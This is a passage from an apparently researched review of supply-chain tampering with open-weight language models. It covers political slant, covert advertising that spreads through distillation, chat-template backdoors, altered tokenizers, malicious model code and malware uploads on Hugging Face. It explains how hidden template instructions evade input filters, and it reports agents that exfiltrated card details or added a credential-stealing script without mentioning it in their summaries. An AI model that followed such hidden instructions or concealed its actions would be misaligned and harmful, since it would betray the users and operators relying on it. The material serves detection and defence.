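The two columns headed "stayed off" come from conversations that closely resembled the intended ones, so mistakes would probably be rarer in ordinary use. A comparison model trained only on examples of the loyal behaviour was much less precise. It stayed off in 78% of conversations without the extreme views and 81% of those about other politicians, and its mistakes were concentrated among politicians similar to the chosen one. This resembles the spread that Graham and colleagues found, and it suggests that a model learns a narrow political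 target only if its training rules out similar targets.

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on ordinary chats, averaged per token and measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.004 nats is tiny for a single token, but it adds up over a text. If the base model writes about 750 tokens, and someone with both sets of weights calculates how likely each model was to write them, the odds would favour the base model by roughly 20 to 1, because 750 × 0.004 is 3, about the natural logarithm of 20. Someone with both models can therefore tell them apart, but an honest quantization also changes the probabilities, so the difference alone does not show that a model has been given a political loyalty.

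Anyone who saw one of these models encourage political violence would recognise the answer as dangerous, so the models are not examples of subtle slant. The experiment is good evidence that training can restrict a behaviour to one politician and one kind of user. It is weaker evidence about mild favouritism, because an attacker would want that in every answer about the politician and because there is no sharp boundary between a fair answer and a mildly favourable one.

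### When a slant counts as tampering

A political lean alone is not evidence of tampering, because models that nobody has tampered with also lean. Phan and colleagues gave several models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and had a judge model compare the framing. A score of 100% would mean no sign of bias in any pair. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the leading commercial models, at 47.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. Qwen3-14B, an open model that people use to build derivatives, scored 20.9%.

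A derivative can also be less slanted than its base. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B to treat the two sides more evenly, and its score rose to 61.5%. A test that counted every political difference from the base model as tampering would reject this version and accept the original.

Some publishers announce that they have changed how a model handles political subjects. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. People can dispute whether the retraining left the model balanced, but Perplexity disclosed the intended change, and users could still choose the original.

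The fairest test of tampering is probably whether the publisher hid a change that would have mattered to users. A political party could openly publish a chatbot that argues for its programme without deceiving anyone who downloads it. Publishing the same model as a neutral homework assistant would be tampering, even if every answer were identical.

Disclosure may not reach everyone, however. The software company that builds a chat tool on a model reads the model's page, but the student who uses the tool sees only a chat window. A partisan model that its publisher labelled honestly can still mislead the student if the company doesn't pass the label on. A publisher can also disclose one change to distract from another. For example, if a publisher advertises that it removed censorship about China, users may attribute any political difference they notice to that change, including an undisclosed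 slant on European elections.

A model's label can also mislead users about its political slant. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Gemma 3 (12B) with three derivatives: Lapa and MamayLM, adapted for Ukrainian, and Saiga, adapted for Russian. For ten disputed claims about Ukraine, the researchers asked each model to divide 100% between the internationally recognised position and the Russian government's. With analytical questions in Russian, Gemma gave the recognised position 70% on average, while the Ukrainian model Lapa gave it only 50.5% and the Russian model Saiga gave it 78%. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone planted these slants, and the researchers think the mix of training texts is a likelier cause.

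### Comparing a derivative with its base

Kamińska and Klynina put the same questions to the original model and its derivatives, which is the most direct way to find out whether somebody's changes altered a model's politics. Because the derivatives started from the same weights, a consistent difference in their answers probably comes from what happened afterwards. Lapa's answers in Russian were 19.5 percentage points below Gemma's on average, so its makers' changes, whatever they were, moved it towards the Russian government's position. (The researchers report their main results relative to the average of all four models, which partly reflects the derivatives themselves. Comparing each derivative with Gemma avoids this.)

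The tester needs enough answers to distinguish a slant from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of negative answers from the base model and the derivative. For Alpaca's shift on abortion, from 10% to 32%, n is about 50, while for a shift from 10% to 15% it is about 680. Detecting a modest slant may therefore take hundreds of questions on each topic, and a tester who doesn't know which topic is slanted has to repeat this for every subject that might matter.

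The wording of the questions can reverse the slant a test finds. In Russian, MamayLM supported the recognised position 7.5 percentage points more than Gemma did when the questions asked for a detailed analysis, but 6.5 points less when they were short and conversational. Gemma was also inconsistent in its own answers. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it wrote that the evidence for this was significantly stronger, but then gave the position only 35%.

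Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, compare two versions of a model without anyone having to score the politics of the answers. They ask both versions the same questions several times, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the averages of the two groups are. They then shuffle the answers between the groups many times and measure the similarity again. If the real groups are less similar than almost all the shuffled ones, the two versions probably behave differently.

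One detection test was tried on models with hidden instructions to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general, not the theory. In each of three commercial models, the test detected at least 61 of 62 altered versions and wrongly flagged at most one of 38 unaltered ones.

The test is less useful for derivatives. It shows that answers have changed, but not whether they moved left or right, or whether the change is political. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a typing error in a model's instructions can trigger it, and they did not try it on models with altered weights. Most fine-tuned models are meant to answer differently from their base, so the test would probably flag many legitimate ones.

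A tester also needs to know which model is the base, and most uploaders do not list one. Without that information, a tester can still detect a slant with matched questions like those of Phan and colleagues, but cannot tell who introduced it. If the base model already has the slant, the altered and unaltered copies may give equally biased answers, so comparing them would show no difference.

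## Hidden advertising and commercial slant

A publisher can also slant a model to make money. When a student asks which laptop to buy, the model might name one brand more often than it otherwise would, praise that brand, leave out a cheaper rival or add a link to a shop. The publisher might own the brand or earn a commission on each sale.

Added links are easier to find than the other changes, because anyone who collects the model's answers can search for them. Extra mentions and praise are harder to judge, because an unaltered model also recommends products. If the model omits a rival product, a reader can't tell from one answer, and a tester has to compare many answers to notice.

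### Advertising that a service discloses

Chatbot companies are also planning to advertise openly. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) cites announcements from Perplexity, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many countries require publishers to disclose advertising, but the notice doesn't have to be prominent. Some publishers make it easy to miss, because advertisements work better on readers who don't recognise them.

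A service could sell advertising in a model's answers in two ways. Advertisers could bid for a position, such as one paragraph, which would keep the advertisement partly separate from the rest of the answer. Their bids could instead change the probability of each next word, so that the whole answer leans towards whoever paid most. One proposal of the second kind limits how far the answer may move from what the model would say without advertising. A covert distributor must also balance promoting a product against staying close to the base model, so it may use very similar techniques. The service and the distributor differ in whether they tell users about the advertising, and an anonymous uploader has little reason to do so.

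### From a teacher model to its students

A hidden promotion can reach people who never downloaded the tampered model, because distillation can pass it from a "teacher" model to a smaller "student" model trained on the teacher's answers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a promotion passes from teacher to student in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*.

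The researchers invented a company called Gibble and placed answers promoting it among the 10,000 examples used to fine-tune a teacher, a Google Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. In the targeted version of the attack, 25 examples (0.25%) promoted Gibble, all of them summaries of product reviews. In the untargeted version, 50 examples (0.5%) promoted it, spread across a mixture of tasks. The researchers then trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from ten kinds of task. The table shows how often the finished models promoted the company.

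| Version | Task tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Product-review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted | Tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is small given that results varied between runs by roughly ten percentage points for the teacher and seven for the student. But students also promoted Gibble more often than their teachers did in three other pairings. In one, the rate on product reviews was 55.6% for a Gemma teacher and 74.6% for a student from Alibaba's Qwen family.

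The sixfold rise on new tasks is much larger, probably because of the make-up of the student's training data. The teacher was trained on 50 promotional answers among 10,000. It then promoted Gibble in about 69% of its own answers, so the student was trained on roughly 3,500 promotional answers among 5,000, spread over every task, with few examples of when to leave the company out. In the targeted version, only about 350 of the 5,000 answers would have mentioned Gibble, all in one task, and the other 4,500 or so trained the student not to mention it elsewhere. That may be why the promotion did not spread even to summaries of film reviews, whereas training on dry answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1's views on policing.

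Untargeted promotion would be hard to miss. When asked to judge an answer about a man who had seen blood on his hands, the student output "True" and then recommended a Gibble app for learning about germs. Targeted promotion fits in better. A summary of a complaint about thin, broken glass ended by suggesting that the reader try Gibble Shopping instead.

Because the company is invented, unaltered models never mentioned it, and the researchers could count every unprompted mention as an effect of the attack. A promotion may not need a brand, since a whole industry, such as meat production, could benefit. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained a teacher model to suggest meat dishes while summarising recipe reviews, it did so in 46.8% of answers and its student model did so in 72.4%. A link to a fake shop also passed from teacher to student, appearing in 82.8% of the teacher's answers and 92.2%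 of the student's.

The altered models scored about as well as clean ones on a sample of MMLU questions, so the test did not reveal the attack. Filters on the training data also failed to find it. One model wrote the promotional answers and another criticised them until the promotion was hard to notice. These answers read more smoothly than ordinary examples, with an average perplexity of 7.8 against 14.1, and an AI judge gave both similar bias scores.

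Chaudhari and colleagues suggest setting rules for each task, for example that a summary of a product review must not recommend another product. A checker can apply such a rule without knowing which brand the attacker favours. The researchers propose checking training data this way, but a user could check a downloaded model's answers the same way.

The attackers in this study are contractors who slip examples into a laboratory's training data. Someone who controls the whole training process should find it at least as easy to plant the promotion. The student model's maker may be honest, and comparing the student's weights with its base model's would not reveal that the promotion came from the teacher.

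### Resellers and republished models

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes two kinds of "advertisement embedding attack", which insert promotions or propaganda into answers. In the first, the attacker runs or takes over a service that resells access to closed models. The server adds hidden instructions and prepared material to a user's question before forwarding it, and can also edit the reply. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a hub.

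The paper illustrates the first route with six questions to Google's Gemini 2.5. With the hidden material added, the model recommended a gambling site as investment advice and diet pills from a "sponsor". That material already contained answers to the same questions, and the paper gives no success rate, so the examples show only that the attack can work.

For the second route, they fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3, which took an hour on a consumer graphics card. The models reproduced almost 100% of the prepared answers, but those answers contained false history and hate speech, not advertisements, and the paper does not report how the models handled other questions. Reciting a prepared answer is much easier than working a product into an answer to a new question. Chaudhari and colleagues provide better evidence that a model with altered weights can work a product into new answers.

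The proposed defence is an instruction, placed before the user's text, that tells the model to ignore any request to promote products. Guo and colleagues say that this works against resellers but report no figures. They acknowledge that it does not protect against altered weights, because there is then no added request for the model to ignore. It also could not stop a reseller from editing the reply afterwards.

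They also say they discovered the attack in underground markets, where people were distributing models altered to send visitors to gambling sites. Their only source for this is the 2023 PoisonGPT article, which is about a model altered to state a false fact. Neither their paper, nor the distillation study, nor the 2026 research on detecting advertisements documents a real case of someone publishing altered weights to covertly promote a product.

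### Can a classifier spot the advertisement?

Teams in Touché, an academic competition on the analysis of arguments, wrote answers with hidden advertisements and built classifiers to detect them, as Heineking, Zelch and colleagues describe in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (2025). The teams could train on about 17,000 chatbot answers from *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). A language model had inserted an advertisement into about 6,000 of these answers.

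In the writing task, each entry produced 367 answers to 100 questions, and the organisers ran their own classifier on them. The classifier missed 27.9% of the advertisements from the best entry, 14.2% and 9.0% from the next two, and 0.4% from a simple baseline that added a stock sentence recommending the product. Some of the missed advertisements may be worth little to an advertiser, because the organisers read a sample of answers and found 20 in which the model had attached the product's selling points to something else.

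*JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights wrote several versions of each answer, and another copy of the model scored how noticeable the advertisement was. The team then fine-tuned the model towards the less noticeable versions. They published the result on Hugging Face under a name that includes the word "advertise", so it is unlikely to be mistaken for an ordinary assistant. The model also has to be told which product to promote, but a covert distributor could use its answers to train another model that promotes the product without being told.

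The classifiers had to find the 2,055 answers that contained advertisements among 6,748. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contained an advertisement, and recall is the share of advertisements found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, best entry (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
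| Git Gud, best entry | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| TeamCMU | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 |
| JU-NLP, second entry | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.511 |

Dutta and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 in their abstract, but their classifiers scored 0.773 and 0.511 in the contest. The contest used newer advertisements from a wider range of models, so the classifiers had probably learned the style of the older advertisements.

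Advertisements appeared in 30% of the contest answers, which makes the classifiers' flags look more reliable than they would be if advertisements were rarer. The winning classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of answers without an advertisement. If only 100 of 10,000 answers contained advertisements, it would find 76 of them and raise nearly 900 false alarms. The runner-up would find 47 and raise about 35 false alarms. The runner-up would be more useful for checking a downloaded model, because a tester who can ask many questions does not need to catch every advertisement.

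Writers can also tune their advertisements to evade a classifier, as *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes. When the organisers tested the teams' classifiers on one another's answers, TeamCMU's classifier detected 22.5% of the advertisements from the team's own writing system and 66.0% of those from other teams' systems. Another team, Git Gud, had also rewritten advertisements that its classifier caught, but its best classifier still detected more of its own advertisements than of other teams'. Tuning against one classifier therefore does not reliably evade it, and gives no assurance of evading a different one.

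In 2026, Heineking and colleagues tested how well classifiers detect advertisements in models' answers when advertisers change their style. They had newer models insert the same products into the same answers, either openly or covertly, with factual or emotional appeals. Covert advertisements with factual appeals were generally the hardest to find. A classifier that read two sentences at a time found 92.6% of the original advertisements but only 59.2% of the covert factual ones. For a much simpler classifier, light enough to run on a phone, the figures were 91.4% and 43.0%.

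The best classifier read the whole answer and labelled each token as part of an advertisement or not. It found at least 98.8% of the advertisements in every test and wrongly flagged only about ten of 4,316 ordinary answers. However, a model had inserted every advertisement into a finished answer, so the classifier may have partly relied on signs of the insertion. A tampered model would write the whole answer itself, and the researchers say they want to test this next. The method also cannot detect when a model simply omits a rival, because the omission leaves no text to label.

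### What a hidden promotion can earn

A single mention of a brand rarely sells anything, so a promotion usually has to recur before it pays. An attacker's expected income is:

income = N × d × s × m

N is the number of chats about the kind of product, d is the increase in the share of answers that name the brand, s is the chance that an extra mention leads to a sale, and m is what the attacker earns from that sale. The number of answers a tester needs grows roughly with 1/d², by the formula given earlier for comparing a derivative model with its base model. Halving d therefore halves the attacker's income and makes the test about four times as long.

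Suppose the base model names the brand in 20% of answers, and one in every 200 extra mentions leads to a sale. Suppose also that the attacker earns $20 for each pair of running shoes sold and $500 for each student loan, and wants to recover $100, a little more than Paxton-Fear spent altering a model.

| Product | Increase in mentions | Chats needed to earn 100 dollars | Answers needed from each model to detect it |
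|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 10 percentage points | 10,000 | 290 |
| Running shoes | 5 percentage points | 20,000 | 1,090 |
| Student loans | 10 percentage points | 400 | 290 |
| Student loans | 5 percentage points | 800 | 1,090 |

If somebody were collecting the model's answers, they would detect a hidden promotion for shoes long before it recovered its cost, but a small preference for one lender could recover its cost before they noticed it. Commercial attackers therefore have reason to choose products with a high profit per sale, and to be patient.

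The figures in the last column apply only when the tester already suspects a particular brand, so the job is harder in practice. Someone who checked one brand in each of 1,000 product categories would need at least 290,000 answers from each model. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the brands would look suspicious by chance and need a second test. This much testing is feasible for a security company but not for a student choosing a chatbot.

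The attacker also has poor information. Someone who publishes weights cannot see the chats or change the copies people have downloaded, whereas a chatbot service can count clicks and replace an advertisement that fails. The model may keep recommending a shop that has closed or a product that has been discontinued. A commission link would show the attacker which sales came from the model, but the seller has to know whom to pay, so the link could also lead an investigator to the attacker's account. A brand name alone is weaker evidence of who the attacker is, since the company may know nothing about the promotion and a competitor could have planted it to embarrass the company.

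## Tampering with the files around the weights

An attacker who changes a model's weights to plant a promotion or a backdoor risks damaging the model's ordinary abilities. The attacker can avoid that risk by instead altering a file distributed with the weights, such as the chat template, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers and back), or the code that loads the model.

Even Yin and colleagues' null-space backdoors slightly reduce the models' ordinary ability. An altered template can avoid any loss, because the unchanged weights receive the same text as before whenever the trigger is absent. The attacker also doesn't have to train anything or run benchmarks to check for damage from training.

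### One message through the template

Suppose a student asks the college's study-help chatbot which loan to take for the second year. The company's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The first message has the role "system" and contains the company's instructions, such as to be polite and keep to college matters. The student's question comes last and has the role "user".

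The template turns this list into one text. It puts start and end markers around the company's instructions and around each later message, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The tokenizer converts the text into numbers, the model predicts further numbers one at a time, and the tokenizer converts those into the words the student reads.

An attacker can make the template add an instruction while it assembles the text. In the design that Fogel and colleagues tested, the template searches the newest user message for a chosen phrase. If it finds the phrase, it puts a hidden instruction at the very start, ahead of the company's own:

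T′(m) = h + T(m), if the newest user message in m contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, T′ is the altered one, h is the hidden instruction, and + joins two texts.

The student's chat window doesn't show the hidden instruction h, because h was never in the list of messages. The company won't see h either unless it records the finished text that enters the model. A filter that checks incoming messages for attempts at manipulation won't catch h, because the template adds it after the check. A filter on the model's answers could still catch a harmful result. Developers also train chat models to give system instructions, such as h, priority over users' requests.

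The template matches text exactly, so it avoids a weakness of backdoors in the weights, which often respond to fragments of their trigger. But exact matching is poor at recognising topics. A template that searched for "student loan" would miss a student who asked about borrowing money for university. The attacker can instead add the instruction to every conversation and rely on the model to follow it only when relevant, but this changes the text the model receives on ordinary inputs.

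*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this second design on text classification. The hidden instruction was to choose the attacker's category for any text that contained a certain word or sentence. When the trigger was a word, Llama 3.1 (70B) put 99.6% of triggered film reviews in that category, although only half belonged there, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 94%. Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising spam, however, fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, barely better than guessing, so it was probably putting nearly every message in the attacker's category, with or without the trigger.

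### How reliably models follow the hidden instruction

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions using both the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

When the trigger activated the altered template, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. In the other conditions, it changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points and by at most six. Some of the wrong answers would go unnoticed. For example, Llama 3.1 (8B) gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. It also named Sydney as the capital of Australia, an error many readers would recognise.

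In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included it in 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that browsers do not display, and 67% when they had to write it in encoded form. No model produced the link without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model file. Accuracy under attack stayed between 2% and 10% on all four, as expected if every engine runs the same template before running the model.

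An earlier version of the study, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, reported only these tests on chat models. Fogel and colleagues later added 3,868 test runs with agents that used tools for tasks such as banking, travel and office work. The hidden instruction directed the agent to also do something for the attacker, or to use a tool the attacker had supplied. The table shows how often the agent complied.

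| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (8B) | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the agents did what the attacker wanted in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. Their completion rate on ordinary tasks was 3 to 7 percentage points lower with the altered template than with the original. Fogel and colleagues attribute the drop to variation between runs. That is probably right, since the two templates should produce identical text when the trigger is absent, but all three models did worse, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

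The benchmarks come with defences against malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool descriptions. Most of these defences hardly helped, because the hidden instruction reached the model by a different route. One cut Mistral's compliance with the instruction from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent failed every ordinary task while using that defence.

Qwen3's low figures are not good evidence of safety, because it rarely refused. In nearly half of its AgentDojo failures, it skipped the hidden instruction in its written reasoning and dealt only with the user's task. In others, it ran out of room to reason or miscopied an account number.

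Two smaller demonstrations used popular agent software, unmodified. In the first, a shopping agent bought what the user had asked for from a fake shop and, in all four triggered runs, also sent the fake card's details to the researchers' server. In the second, a coding agent prepared a website for release and added a script that stole login credentials from a visitor's browser. The agent did not mention the script in its summary of the work.

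### Are obedient models easier to misuse?

Fogel and colleagues argue that a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow hidden ones more faithfully. In the Llama family, the smallest model still answered 19.2% of questions correctly under attack, while the largest answered 0.2%. The researchers also found that models with high scores on the SORRY-Bench benchmark tended to produce the attacker's link more often. But SORRY-Bench mainly tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, so it measures obedience only indirectly, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

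Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When sorting product reviews into six categories, Llama 3.1 (70B) followed the hidden rule in only 35.6% of triggered cases, while three closed commercial models followed it in 92.5% to 99.8%. An outsider can't alter a closed model's template, so the researchers imitated the attack by putting the rule in the system instructions.

There are exceptions in both studies. An old DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights followed the product-review rule 78.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the far larger Llama. When told to answer wrongly, Qwen3 (4B) still had 67.6% accuracy and the smallest Llama only 19.2%, although Qwen3 was much better at answering ordinary questions. A very weak model may be too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instruction, but among competent models neither size nor general ability reliably predicts whether a model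 will follow one.

Defenders can also use the template's privileged position. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove fake role markers from a user's message and label the rest as untrusted. They tested these templates on seven models, making 100 attempts to talk each one out of its safety rules. On average, the models refused 61% of the attempts with no protection, 67% with a safety instruction from the company, 69% with the protective template and 73% with both. The gains varied by model. The template alone did not improve Mistral's refusal rate, and Llama refused less often with both measures (63%) than with either one alone.

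A company that writes its own safety template protects itself from its users, but not from whoever published the model. Doing so could even make tampering a little harder to notice, because the company can no longer expect its file to match the laboratory's.

### Altered tokenizers

Unlike a hidden instruction, which works only if the model follows it, an altered tokenizer changes the words after the model has generated them.

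The tokenizer's vocabulary pairs tens of thousands of text fragments with numbers. If somebody changed the text beside the number for "Paris" to "London", a model asked for the capital of France would still pick the correct number, but the user would read "London". *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated more harmful attacks, each made by changing a single entry. One sent every web address in the model's output through the attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. A third attached an extra request to every tool request an agent made, and the extra one could send passwords to the attacker.

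The attack works on models in three common file formats, including GGUF. Divyanshu notes that fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so derivative models inherit the altered entry. An attacker could also waste the victim's money by changing how the tokenizer divides text. According to Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift*, the same text may then use two or three times as many tokens, which raises the cost of running the model. An accidental change to the tokenizer file can have the same effect.

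Divyanshu gives no success rates, but the replacement text should appear every time the model picks the altered number. This makes the attack reliable but hard to limit to tool requests. The fragment that ends a tool request is an ordinary punctuation mark, so the model may also write it in a programming lesson, where the student would see the attacker's addition. Altering a rarer fragment would expose the attacker less often but also do less damage.

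### Code that comes with a model

Some models have new designs that standard software can't run on its own, so the publisher includes Python files that describe the calculation. The user normally has to switch on a setting before the software will run these files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found them in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. None of the five platforms studied fully isolates this code from the rest of the user's computer, and some developers wrongly believed that the setting only lets the software read a model's description.

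Custom code is much more common among popular models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need it. A user who refuses all custom code therefore can't use many of the most popular models.

Such code can act as ordinary malware, but Li and colleagues built a slower attack that also works when the victim fine-tunes the model on a computer with no internet connection. The code searches the victim's training data for secrets such as access keys. During fine-tuning, it trains the model to repeat each secret in answer to a particular query, and it leaves the error from this extra training out of the figures that the victim monitors. When the victim later offers the model as an online service, the attacker sends the queries and collects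 the secrets.

In the main experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights repeated the secrets exactly in more than 98% of cases, with limited loss of quality at its intended job. The downloaded weights were clean until the victim's own fine-tuning created the backdoor, so inspecting them before then would have found nothing.

Siddiq and colleagues also scanned the code they collected for signs of malware. They found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most were harmless, such as byte patterns that resemble an unrelated file type. A search for known patterns would probably miss an attack like Li's, because the attack's code looks like an ordinary description of a model.

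### What safetensors prevents

For years, even a file that was supposed to contain only weights could run code when opened. Pickle, Python's usual method of saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, which the computer carries out when it opens the file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this danger by storing only the weights and a block of descriptive text. A program that reads a safetensors file correctly therefore has no code to run.

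Software used with safetensors can still have flaws. The security company Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed safetensors and found that a tool for converting older files to the format could run malicious code. Unit 42 later found that three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, read settings stored in or beside the weights file and treated parts of them as commands. The developers have fixed all three libraries, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaws. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, also reported a flaw that made it possible to bypass PyTorch's weights-only mode, the recommended, safer way to open older files.

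A more serious flaw affected transformers, Hugging Face's own library for loading models. One entry in a model's settings file could make the library download and run a stranger's code, even when the user had left custom code switched off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* counts about 232 million downloads of affected versions between August 2025 and the fix in March 2026. The attack also required an optional package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, so the number of computers exposed was probably far lower than the first figure suggests.

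Even if all this software worked perfectly, safetensors would protect the computer but not the model's answers, because it stores poisoned weights the same way as clean ones. The tokenizer and chat template are usually in separate files that the format does not cover.

GGUF has a similar limit. In 2024 the developers of one program for running GGUF files fixed a flaw that let a chat template execute any code on the computer. A template can still give the model hidden instructions, because these are only text, and templates must be able to write text for the model.

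### Comparing the files with the originals

The last column of the table shows what a user can learn by comparing a suspicious copy with the laboratory's release.

| What the attacker altered | Does safetensors prevent it? | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Program inside an older weights file | Yes | Unexpected commands |
| Model code | No | Added or changed lines of code |
| Chat template | No | Added or changed lines of text |
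| Tokenizer | No | The altered entries |
| Weights | No | Which numbers differ, but rarely what the change does |

Fogel and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of a template, and templates can have hundreds. A person reading the whole template could easily miss the changes, but a program that compares it with the original, such as the one Fogel and colleagues have published, marks them immediately. The same kind of comparison works for a tokenizer's vocabulary, which is also plain text that people can read and edit, as NVIDIA has pointed out. It doesn't work for altered weights, because it would show only differences between numbers.

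Tampering with a template is much harder to recognise without the original. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times about each of 40 altered templates, to see whether it would find harmful instructions. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 answers and missed them all five times in 35 of the templates. It did not flag any clean templates. A comparison with the originals would have shown the added lines in all 40.

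A strict comparison would also flag honest changes to templates, which companies and volunteers often make to suit a particular program or to add tool use. In *Trust at Inference Time* (January 2026), Hodgkinson, who works with the data-analysis company Splunk, examined how much people would still have to read, using data on about 156,000 GGUF models. After software removed duplicates and trivial differences, about 50 templates remained, and he found nothing malicious in them. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, so Hodgkinson's filtering may have set many variants aside. His result was also out of date by November, when Düzgün's scan found templates that attackers had altered.

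Hubs could run these comparisons for everyone, but they have been slow to take on this work. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners, which look for malware and unsafe code, flagged none of them. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. If laboratories cryptographically signed every file in a release, the user's software could at least automatically verify the files that had not been modified.

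An attacker can alter the chat template with almost no loss in the model's quality, but anyone who compares the files with the originals can find the change in minutes and read it in plain language. A hidden line telling the model to recommend one lender is also almost certainly deliberate, while a slant in the weights may be an accident of the training data.

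## What has been found on public model hubs

Attackers publish tampered models on public hubs, but in the best-documented cases they altered the code or settings that came with a model, or uploaded no working model at all. None of the attackers in this table is known to have trained a hidden behaviour into the weights.

| Reported | What the uploads claimed to be | What the attacker altered | Downloads counted | Response |
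|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 100 separate models | Code | No total given | Hugging Face blocked at least one after users complained |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Code | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Hugging Face removed it by 8 May |
| October 2026 | Small Qwen2 test models | Code | More than 32,000 | Hugging Face removed accounts, but new uploads followed |
| 24 November 2026 | Llama and Mistral models | Code, and one chat template | No total given | Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day |
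| 27 November 2026 | "Uncensored" models | Settings, with a hidden program in two files | 2,428 | Hugging Face disabled all five by 28 November |

### Malware presented as a model

In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the software security company JFrog counted around 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code in their files. Most were in PyTorch's format, which could run commands when somebody opened the file. But JFrog found that most such uploads came from researchers and bounty hunters who wanted to show that the attack worked, for example by making the computer open its calculator. According to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, JFrog considered ten of the uploads "truly malicious".

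Intent was hard to judge even when the code was dangerous. One model let someone at an address on a South Korean research network control the victim's computer remotely. A near copy appeared soon afterwards with a different address and a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, though a working remote connection went well beyond a harmless demonstration. Hugging Face blocked another model from the same account as the copy after several reports from users. At the time, the hub labelled suspicious files of this type "unsafe" but still let people download them.

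Later attackers disguised their uploads more carefully. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 had a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script. The script showed fake training messages while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change what victims received without editing anything on Hugging Face. On Windows, the final program collected browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

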